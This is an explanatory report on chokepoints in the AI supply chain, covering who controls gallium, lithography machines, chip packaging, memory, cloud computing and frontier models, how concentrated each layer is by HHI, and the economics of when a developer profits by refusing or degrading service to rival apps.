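# Control of AI Inputs: Who Can Cut Off Access, When They Do It, and What Could Restrain Them

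## What is an AI chokepoint, and how does it give power?

An AI chokepoint is an input to artificial intelligence that many organisations need, few supply and no one can quickly replace. Whoever holds one can stop others from building or using AI, or set conditions for letting them continue. The inputs range from refined metals and chipmaking machines to data centres and finished models, and the holders include both companies and governments. The term comes from geography: *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) starts with the straits and canals that oil tankers must pass through, such as Hormuz and Suez, and extends the term to any point where dependency is concentrated and a disruption does damage far beyond its location.

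The AI stack is the chain of inputs behind an AI product. A supplier is upstream of its customers, closer to the raw materials, and its customers are downstream, closer to the end user.

### One chatbot, traced back

Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, has an AI assistant in the portal where patients write to their doctors. A patient with a new symptom can let the assistant ask a few follow-up questions and draft a fuller message. The hospital supplies the triage instructions that guide those questions. The model, the trained program that produces the text, comes from OpenAI, one of the few companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). The hospital uses the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

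This kind of connection, which lets a customer's software use a model that stays on someone else's machines, is called an API (application programming interface). Answering each patient's question requires inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The largest cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out compute and are called hyperscalers.

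Below the cloud providers, most large AI services depend on much the same suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names the main ones. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and supplies the software that developers use to program them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures such chips and packages them with fast memory from a small group of Korean and American firms. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

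Manufacturers use gallium compounds in laser diodes and in circuits for high-performance computers, among other things, though the processor itself is silicon (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*, US Geological Survey data sheet). Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and nearly all of these refiners are in China.

Calling the AI supply chain a "chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents to link about 9,700 organisations, and treats them as a network in which a firm can be upstream of a partner in one deal and downstream of it in another. ASML buys its optics and lasers from specialists. American chip designers need Asian factories, and those factories need foreign machines. Nobody in the network is self-sufficient, and a customer that depends on a supplier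 may control something else the supplier wants.

A hospital can also avoid depending on part of the stack by using an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so the hospital can run it on machines it chooses without the developer's continuing consent, though it still needs chips.

### What makes an input a chokepoint

An AI input is a chokepoint only when customers cannot do without it, few suppliers offer it, and replacing it takes longer than customers can wait.

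The Vanderbilt assistant does not currently meet the test of necessity. Patients can still send their messages as they typed them, so losing the model would slow the staff down but would not stop anyone's care. The hospital plans to make the assistant the default, and dependence often grows this way, without anyone deciding on it. Wood cautions that a shortage of skilled workers can hold back a whole industry but is not a chokepoint unless it sits at a single node whose failure blocks the rest.

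*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper about Hungary's battery industry, argues that a chokepoint exists when a critical input runs through one foreign-controlled conduit, but not when a country can get it through several. However, several companies under one government amount to a single conduit if the government can give them all the same order. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds this pattern among AI models, where a dozen providers share the usage but most of the organisations that produce frontier models are based in the United States and China.

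How quickly a customer can replace a supplier depends on details that market statistics leave out. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists switching costs, how long customers need to test and approve a new part, how much inventory they hold, and how long it takes to build new capacity. For example, a rival chip may be available, but the customer's engineers would have to rewrite their software to use it.

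For these reasons, a large market share is not enough to create a chokepoint. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. It measures only how few suppliers there are. The antitrust lawyer Alan Silberman (2007) gave the example of a manufacturer that holds 65 to 80 percent of a market for years, although a competitor could have a product ready within a year at modest cost. In the real case of cobalt, China refines 79 percent of the supply, but according to Akimitsu, cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Rare-earth magnets have no comparable substitute, since ferrite magnets have roughly a tenth of the magnetic strength.

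A modest market share, by contrast, can understate a supplier's power. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) calls AI models the industry's final bottleneck, while Akimitsu ranks them among its least concentrated layers. Both can be right, because a company choosing its first model has a dozen suppliers to pick from, but once it has built its products around one of them, it depends on that supplier and would find it costly to switch.

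Price is an equally poor guide. Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a server, doubling its price would raise the server's cost by a tenth of one percent. But a manufacturer with no gallium cannot make the part that needs it, so Akimitsu concludes that the danger lies almost entirely in losing the input rather than in paying more for it.

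The reasoning is sound, but buyers fared better in the only real test so far than it would suggest. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the ban for one year in November 2025. Schnebele estimates that American gallium imports still more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, at an average price about 30 percent higher. Some of that gallium may have arrived after China lifted the ban. But China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, so much of the rest probably came from there through third countries. Even a near-monopolist needs some way to control resale, which is hard to police when a year's imports weigh about as much as one truckload.

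### How dependence becomes power

The classic account of how trade turns into political influence is *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which the economist Albert Hirschman published in 1945 with Nazi Germany's dealings in south-eastern Europe in mind. Trade benefits both sides, but either government can interrupt it, so influence depends on which side would suffer more. Suppose commerce between two countries makes up 2 percent of the large one's trade and half of the small one's. An interruption would be a nuisance for the large country and a crisis for the small one, and both governments know this before either makes a demand. A large state can deliberately create this imbalance by steering its trade toward smaller partners. Offering generous terms helps because it increases what those partners would lose by ending the trade.

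Hirschman called this the influence effect. He paired it with a supply effect. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing at interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect again today, as states use trade to stockpile resources and move their business to reliable partners so that pressure from others hurts them less.

Three decades later, Hirschman found his own argument incomplete. Unequal dependence gives the stronger country leverage, but it also gives the weaker one a motive to escape. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he pointed out that the weaker country has every reason to concentrate on ending its dependence, while the stronger one is busy with larger matters.

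While Hirschman studied pairs of countries, Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at whole networks in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Businesses like to connect where others already have, because a service with many users is worth more and a central exchange is cheaper to run. Over time, a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Nobody designs these hubs as weapons. For example, European and American banks built SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions relied on it.

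A state with authority over such a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can observe every inmate. Even if the hub is on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to gather information and to exclude banks. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could also gather information over the internet, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other countries be shut out.

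Farrell and Newman's theory fits some layers of the AI stack better than others. They exclude ordinary commodity markets with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. Gallium has one dominant source, but it is still a commodity, and its seller learns little about what the buyer does with it. Hirschman's older account of one-sided dependence fits it well enough. Clouds and hosted models are much closer to hubs, because the companies that run them can both watch users and cut them off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer could not have seen this. Contracts and technical design can also limit what a provider learns. Vanderbilt, for example, states that the provider of its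 model retains none of its patients' information.

In that example a company does the watching, whereas Farrell and Newman wrote about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, words the definition more broadly, as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That wording covers a cloud company as well as a treasury department. The advantage is also no longer mainly American. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman describe a United States that must now defend itself against chokepoints that others control.

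### Refusing, and stopping short of refusal

The holder of a chokepoint can use it in several ways. One is to withhold access from someone who has never had it, as when a chipmaker declines a customer or a government denies a licence under an export control. Export controls are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Another is to revoke access that someone already has. In June 2026, after an American export-control directive, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones.

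Revoking access to an input usually hurts a customer more than never granting it, because the customer has already arranged its work around the input. Revocation is also easier with services than with goods. If a supplier halts chip deliveries, the customer still has the chips it already received, but it loses access to a hosted model as soon as the developer switches it off.

The holder of a chokepoint can degrade access by making it slower, more expensive or worse without cutting it off. Brookings reports that when OpenAI changed the connection points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that relied on them faced expensive migrations. Companies retire old versions for ordinary reasons, so worse service is weak evidence of hostile intent, but the customer pays for the migration either way. A holder can also attach conditions to access. In a gated release, for example, only users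 approved by the developer or a government may use the model.

The holder of a chokepoint may never need to cut anyone off. Thorsten Käseberg, summarising a formal model by Clayton and colleagues, says this kind of power comes from inputs that are widely used and have poor substitutes, because they make threats feasible and valuable. For example, a company might lose 100 if its supplier cut it off and 10 if it accepted the supplier's new terms. It is better off accepting if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in ten. The supplier then gets its terms and keeps the customer. A list of actual cut-offs will therefore miss some uses of this power. But a year without cut-offs does not necessarily involve hidden coercion, since the supplier may have no wish to threaten anyone.

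### Power over whom?

Warnings that AI will concentrate power mix three different worries. One is market power, a firm's ability to raise prices, dictate terms or keep out competitors. Its most severe form here is foreclosure, in which a firm uses its control of an input to shut out or weaken a rival that depends on it. A cloud company that also sells its own models could do this to a model developer that rents its machines. Brookings raises this worry when it asks who will get to innovate and compete.

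A chokepoint can also give one state power over others. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries without a frontier developer can use the best models only with the permission of the states that have one. Breaking up a dominant firm would do little to change this, because ten competing American companies would all still be under the US government's authority.

The remaining worry is that a small group, such as a company's leadership or a faction in government, could control so much of what others in its society depend on that elections, courts and rival institutions no longer restrain it. The evidence for this is mostly by analogy. Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a dominant firm has both the money and a good reason to buy political influence, which then protects its market position. If the same happens in AI, market power could grow into political control.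 But controlling a profitable bottleneck is still far from ruling a country, and a concentration index doesn't measure how close a firm is to doing so.

How serious any of these worries is depends on who can cut off access and what would make them willing to do it. Their ability depends on what substitutes exist, what the law allows and whether goods could leak through third countries. To be willing, they would need a reason strong enough to justify losing customers and risking retaliation.

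## Who controls the key inputs to AI?

The number of suppliers who could cut a customer off varies widely along the AI stack. To compare the layers, Akimitsu calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for each of them. If the suppliers in a market hold shares s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, written as fractions, the formula is:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into a working AI chip, is a simple example. TSMC does about 90 percent of it, so the index is 0.9 squared times 10,000, or 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers that the data group together, but this hardly matters here because the index would rise only to 8,200 even if one rival did all of the remaining 10 percent.

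Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value. For packaging, that number is about 1.2. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized suppliers.

The table gives Akimitsu's values as of July 2026. It also lists the government with the most direct authority over each leading holder, which is that of the country where the holder is based. Other governments may also have leverage over the same company through the parts, software or factories it depends on.

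| Input | Leading holder and share | Home government | HHI | Equal suppliers that would give the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Largest provider, 19% | United States and China for most providers | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% together | United States | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | South Korea | 4,174 | 2.4 |
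| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | Taiwan | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | China | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition in AI focuses on the wrong end of the stack, since the index is lowest for models and rises steeply upstream. American antitrust law can also do the least about the most concentrated layers. It can block a deal between two cloud companies, but it cannot create a competitor to ASML or break up another country's refining industry.

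However, the table mixes two units. The gallium row measures a country's share, and all the other rows measure companies' shares. If every row is counted by country, the index varies much less between layers. The three American cloud companies together hold 63 percent of the market, so the cloud index by country is at least 63 squared, or 3,969. In memory, the index implies that Samsung and Micron each have a little over a fifth of the market. Samsung is Korean, like SK Hynix, so South Korea has nearly four-fifths and the index by country is about 6,600. Counted this way, every layer in the table has an index of at least 1,800. The company figures are useful to a customer worried about a company's decisions, but they offer little reassurance to one worried about a government's.

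### Minerals: control that someone built

China's hold on gallium is not explained by geology. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, and production in 2025 was about 900 tonnes. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product from which gallium can be recovered, but extract almost none of the gallium. According to Akimitsu, Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared.

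Other minerals show the same pattern. China has about 1 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. It has 32 percent of graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of graphite. Akimitsu finds that the index is lower for reserves than for mining for every mineral with reserve figures, and highest for refining where those figures are also available. Other countries could build their own refineries, but an established competitor can cut its prices until a newcomer fails.

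What this control is worth depends on how the holder uses it. In Akimitsu's cost-share rule, θ is the input's share of a product's cost. It equals px/C, where p is the input's price, x the quantity needed for each unit of the product, and C the product's total cost. Economists write the rule as an elasticity, the percentage change in cost for each 1 percent change in price:

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

The rule is exact for small price changes. For large increases it gives an upper limit, because buyers will use less of the input if they can.

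For gallium in a finished chip, θ is close to zero, so the danger there is lost supply, not a higher price.

The rule leads to a different conclusion for AI hardware. Akimitsu cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a very large AI data centre. A 10 percent rise in server prices would then raise the total by about 6 percent. A dominant chip supplier can therefore put real pressure on its customers just by raising prices, while a gallium exporter has to stop deliveries to do so.

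### Machines, factories and chips

ASML has a monopoly, so the index for its market is at the maximum, but related markets are less concentrated. Five firms supply 70 percent of all chipmaking equipment, and five supply 90 percent of silicon wafers. Three firms supply 74 percent of chip design software, a market with an index of 2,030.

TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* (La Nación, Costa Rica). Akimitsu puts 92 percent of the world's most advanced processor manufacturing in Taiwan. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, bringing some production under direct American jurisdiction. TSMC still owns the technology and know-how, so customers depend on the same supplier at both locations.

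Nvidia designs about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, according to analysts' estimates cited by Akimitsu. Its exact share depends on how it is measured. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of how many requests the world's chips could serve when models work as agents on long tasks. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell family of chips provided about 73 percent of this capacity but 50 percent of peak computing power. The latest generation of Google's own chips, called TPUs, provided about 14 percent of the agent capacity. These figures are theoretical, and in a test with one large model, a leading Nvidia chip's actual output was about half of what the calculation predicted.

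As an American company, Nvidia needs US government permission to sell advanced chips to China. Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has considered sales of one older model, the H200, case by case, according to the think tank IFP (2026).

China's main alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated collection of estimates, projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1 percent if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Memory scores only about half as high as packaging on the index, but its three suppliers are all in South Korea or the United States. A Chinese buyer's access therefore depends on whether those two governments would both agree to shut it out.

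### Electricity: a bottleneck without a holder

AI chips need power, and new power is hard to get. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections that they will use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. A new power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build.

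A shortage of electricity can stop a project as surely as a shortage of chips. But no company or state controls the American electricity supply the way ASML controls lithography. Many firms generate electricity from many fuels, and the delays come from engineering and approval procedures. Nobody could end the shortage simply by deciding to, or easily use it against one rival nationwide.

Locally, though, regulators do influence who gets connected to the grid. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes how Ireland's energy regulator adopted a separate connection policy for data centres, and how Ohio introduced special tariffs to make them bear more of the financial risk of expanding the grid. Such regulators can delay a data centre or make it more expensive, but they have less power over its owner than TSMC has over a chip designer with no other supplier, because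 the owner can build in another region.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that expanding the US power supply will not be a problem and that ASML will be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. If he is right, the tightest limit on AI will shift from power, which no single party controls, to chipmaking machines that only ASML makes.

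### Which countries have the computing power?

Data centres combine chips and electricity, so computing capacity is a good guide to who could train and run advanced models without anyone else's permission. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

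The American lead is growing. The United States acquired 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average, partly because of export controls.

Estimates of the gap differ. A split of 72 to 10 gives the United States about seven times as much computing power as China, whereas 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16. Some of the difference may come from counting computing power by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would bring the ratio close to 16.

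An older Epoch AI count, based on known chip clusters, put China's share at 15 percent in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese numbers in such data are a lower bound, because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. All of these sources put the United States far ahead, but none can support a precise ratio.

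The United States has 5,427 data centres and China has 449, according to La Nación, but these counts are less useful because data centres differ widely in size. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These figures measure AI computing capacity more directly than the cloud index of 1,410, which uses revenue from cloud services as a stand-in for capacity. The five companies don't rent out all of their capacity, because they also use their chips for their own models and products.

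### What the cloud companies own in model developers

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. They get the chips largely from cloud companies, some of which also build competing models. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The study draws partly on the companies' internal documents.

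According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received significant equity or rights to profits, as well as a share of certain revenues. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no voting rights. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and at least one of the three partnerships gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

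Much of the money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI committed to spend billions on Microsoft's. The FTC staff call this circular spending. The arrangement also limited the investors' risk. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

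Several of the agreements restricted whom the partners could deal with. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019 and had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. At least one developer, which the FTC does not name, could not release a new model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or offer its direct customers a substantially better version. These conditions give the cloud company some control over how other customers reach the model, even though it does not own the developer.

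Some agreements also gave the cloud companies access to the developers' technology. One cloud company internally described its partnership as a bridge to becoming an important model developer itself. At least one wanted to keep a leading developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

These ties give a cloud company reasons both to supply AI developers and to refuse them. Cutting off a developer that it partly owns would damage its investment. To protect that investment, it might also favour that developer over others that need the same scarce chips. The FTC staff raised this possibility but did not try to establish whether it had happened. They made no finding about whether the agreements were legal or harmed competition. The British competition authority also looked into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and then closed its inquiries.

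The FTC's study describes late 2024 and early 2025, and some of it is out of date. OpenAI no longer depends on one cloud, and by April 2026 it was getting its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic still got its computing power mainly from its two cloud investors, Google and Amazon.

### Are models really the least concentrated layer?

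Akimitsu's index of about 1,150 for models rests on data from one company, OpenRouter, whose platform lets customers send requests to many developers' models through a single connection. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider on OpenRouter had 19 percent of the activity, and every other provider had less than 16 percent. But customers who use a platform like this have already made it easy to switch between models, so they are probably less attached to any one developer than a company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figure is a snapshot of one platform.

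Spending data give a very different result. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that the four largest suppliers received 40, 27, 21 and 8 percent of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025. The squares of these shares add up to an index of about 2,830, which is well above the American threshold of 1,800 and twice the index for cloud.

Menlo invests in Anthropic, which it ranks first, so its ranking warrants some caution. But the ranking barely affects the index, which would still be about 2,650 if the top three companies had split their combined 88 percent equally.

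Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, but Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The two figures differ partly because they measure different things, activity and revenue. Users of an open-weight model need not pay its developer, so heavy use may bring in little revenue.

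Both measures help in judging who a cut-off could hurt. Activity on OpenRouter shows that customers have working alternatives, and spending shows which suppliers businesses rely on most. Akimitsu is right that memory, packaging and lithography are more concentrated than models on either measure. The claim that models are the least concentrated layer is much weaker, because by spending they are more concentrated than both cloud services and chip-design software.

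Models also look concentrated when counted by country. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of the organisations that produce frontier models rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in 2026. The 2026 value covers only 23 models, released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce this value, and moving two models from the first country to the second would lower it to about 4,930.

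The figures for 2025 are firmer. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American organisations released 68, which gives an index of about 4,000. Stanford's AI Index, which covers "notable" models instead, counts 50 from the United States and 30 from China for the same year, so which country is ahead depends on the list used. But in Akimitsu's data the two countries together produced about 90% of frontier models, so most other governments depend on one or the other.

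### What the index cannot show

The HHI doesn't measure how long customers would need to leave a supplier. The FTC points out that CUDA, the software platform that millions of developers use to program Nvidia's chips, works only with those chips. A developer with a multi-year spending commitment to one cloud would also have to get out of that contract. Several suppliers can also depend on the same input. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that models from different developers may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip. A business that buys from three developers as insurance could then lose all three at once.

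Stocks also matter, but the index ignores them. A factory with a year's supply of gallium can wait out a short ban. A customer's existing chips protect it for less time, because others keep adding new ones. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A company that received no new chips that year would have kept its capacity, but its share of the world total would have fallen to just over a fifth of what it had been.

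The index also does not measure how willing a supplier is to cut off access. ASML and China's gallium industry have almost the same score, but ASML's machines are so expensive that each refusal means giving up a large sale. Buyers spend so little on gallium that China's government can stop exports without losing much money.

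## When does it pay a company to refuse or degrade access?

A refusal costs the supplier a sale, so a company that only sells an input has little commercial reason to turn customers away. But many AI developers also sell finished products that compete with their customers'. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models to the makers of programming tools such as Cursor and Windsurf, and also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code. If Cursor lost access to Claude, some of its users might move to Claude Code. Economists have long disagreed about whether such gains make refusal worthwhile.

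### The case that exclusion gains nothing

In the late 1970s, Robert Bork, Richard Posner and other members of the Chicago School argued that a monopolist gains nothing by shutting out the firms that buy from it. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) summarises the reasoning. Consumers buy only one final product, so there is only one monopoly profit to earn, and the monopolist can already collect all of it through the price of the input.

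Suppose people will pay $30 a month for an AI programming tool, and making the tool costs $10 per user on top of the model. A developer with the only usable model can charge toolmakers $20 per user, which is as much as it would earn by selling a tool itself. If one toolmaker can make the tool for $8, the developer can charge it $22, which is more than the $20 it would earn by replacing that toolmaker.

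Rey and Tirole accept this logic but point out that a monopolist often cannot collect the whole profit, because it cannot promise to limit its own sales. They compare the monopolist to a patent owner. The first company to buy a licence will pay a lot only if few others get one, but once it has paid, the owner is tempted to sell more.

Suppose, for example, that a product's price is $100 minus the number of units on the market, and that the input costs nothing to make. The highest possible profit is $2,500, from selling 50 units at $50. The supplier could try to collect it by selling enough input for 25 units to each of two firms, Alpha and Beta, for $1,250 each. But once Beta has agreed, the supplier and Alpha can make more money together if Alpha secretly buys enough for 37.5 units. The price then falls to $37.50, and Beta takes in $937.50 from units that cost it $1,250.

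If Beta expects this, it will not pay $1,250. In Rey and Tirole's model, the supplier then sells about 33 units to each firm and earns roughly $2,220. With ten firms, it would earn only about $830. It can earn $2,500 again by dealing with a single firm, or by making the product itself and refusing to supply anyone else. Exclusion therefore restores a monopoly profit that the supplier would otherwise lose, without creating a second one.

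This theory only partly fits AI developers. They publish prices for most customers, which leaves less room for secret deals, and none of them has a monopoly. Rey and Tirole also consider a supplier whose customers can turn to an inferior substitute. If that supplier also competes with its customers, it will often do best by selling them a limited amount, because it earns nothing from a rival that buys the substitute.

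### A break-even example

The following figures are an illustration and do not describe any real company. A developer earns a profit of $4 a month on each person who uses its model through a rival's app, and $10 on each person who uses its own app. The rival has 100 users. If the developer cuts the rival off, it loses $400 a month, and it gains $10 for every user who moves to its own app. The cut-off therefore pays only if more than 40 of the 100 users move. In general, the share that must move is:

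break-even share = profit per user through the rival ÷ profit per user in the developer's own app

The Chicago argument applies if the developer could raise its profit on the rival's users from $4 to $10, because a cut-off would then never pay. The example therefore works only if something holds the fee down, such as a long contract or competition from other developers.

But competition from other developers also makes a cut-off less effective. Suppose the rival switches to another company's model and keeps 70 of its 100 users. The developer still loses the full $400, because the rival no longer uses its model for any of them. Even if the other 30 all move to the developer's app, it gains only $300.

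Shapiro (2005), in *Exclusionary Conduct*, testimony to an American commission on antitrust law, similarly measures a supplier's advantage as the price at which a customer could get an equivalent input elsewhere, minus what the input costs the supplier to provide. Shapiro also treats a flat refusal as a very high price. A supplier can refuse without saying so by quoting a price it knows the customer won't accept, or by negotiating very slowly.

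The difficulty of switching can raise or lower the number of users who move. If the rival has built its app closely around one model, it may need months to adapt to another, and frustrated users will leave in the meantime. But users with years of settings and saved work in the rival's app may put up with a worse model for a while, and some of those who do leave will choose a third company's app.

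Refusing one customer may also make others fear they are next. If they withdraw $2 of business for every $4 the developer loses directly, its total loss is $600 and the break-even share rises to 60 percent. The loss can begin before anyone has been refused. In the mid-1990s, AT&T made telephone equipment and sold much of it to regional phone companies, which were about to become its competitors in phone service. Rey and Tirole explain that these companies had reason to fear that AT&T would favour its own phone business, and might have bought their equipment elsewhere. AT&T split off its manufacturing arm in 1995. Rey and Tirole show that under some conditions a supplier earns more by giving up the ability to exclude.

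Degrading access can pay when cutting it off does not. Suppose the developer earns $4 on each of the rival's 100 users and slows the service just enough that 20 leave, with half of those moving to the developer's app. The developer loses $80 and gains $100. If it cuts off access, 30 users leave and half of them move to its app, so it gains $150 but loses the full $400 it earned through the rival. Slowing the service is better for the developer because it keeps earning $4 on each user who stays with the rival, provided the slowdown does not make the rival switch models.

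### A formal model of degraded service

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) builds a full model of this trade-off. One developer supplies inference to several rival apps and also runs its own app. It first sets the fee each rival pays and the quality of service each app receives, including its own. Quality covers speed, reliability, the amount of text the AI model can take in at once, and access to features. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Each app maker then chooses how much effort to put into its product and what to charge, and consumers pick an app.

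An app's quality in the eyes of consumers, Q, depends on the quality of the service, q, and on the app maker's own effort, e:

Q = α × q + (1 − α) × e

The weight α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the model. Besanson sets it by judgement, at 0.7 to 0.8 for programming tools and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing.

The developer's profit consists of what its own app earns, plus the rivals' fees, minus the cost of providing the service. If it gives the rivals worse service, some of their users will switch to its app. But worse service also discourages rivals from entering, and those that stay away pay no fee. The developer gives its own app better service than the rivals when:

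α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the extra profit the developer earns from widening the gap in quality, where m is its profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the fee income the developer puts at risk, where p is the fee, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, q is the quality that rivals get, and η is the percentage by which ρ changes when q changes by 1 percent.

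Suppose the developer's app has 40 percent of the market, two rivals have 20 percent each, and α is 0.8. Besanson's baseline values are 0.15 for the fee and 0.5 for both ρ and η, and the model's pricing rule gives the developer a margin of about 1.67. The left side is then 0.43 and the right side is 0.25, so the developer discriminates. On a scale from 0 to 1, its own app gets service of quality 0.32 and the rivals get 0.15.

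However, most of that gap exists because the developer serves its own app so well, not because it treats the rivals badly. With the same numbers, a developer that had no app of its own would give the rivals service of quality 0.19, and competing with them lowers that by only about 0.05. An auditor who measured only the gap could not tell how much of it came from each cause.

The gap grows when the model matters more to an app's quality and when the developer's own app is more profitable. It shrinks when rivals pay higher fees, when they are quicker to leave and when good service costs more to provide. Poor service also hurts a rival indirectly. With fewer users, the rival earns less from improving its app, so it invests less and the parts of the app that don't depend on the model get worse too.

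### Why not just raise the price?

A developer that wants to weaken a rival could also charge it more. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026), a policy essay that shares its title with the formal paper, gives several reasons to expect worse service instead. Small delays can ruin a product such as a live voice assistant. Outsiders cannot see whose requests the developer handles first. And the developer can always attribute slow service to limited capacity, safety checks or measures against abuse, while a price rise aimed at one competitor is hard to explain away. The essay also cites research on competing platforms suggesting that a platform may prefer its rivals "living but not thriving", because weak rivals still attract users to the platform without threatening its own products.

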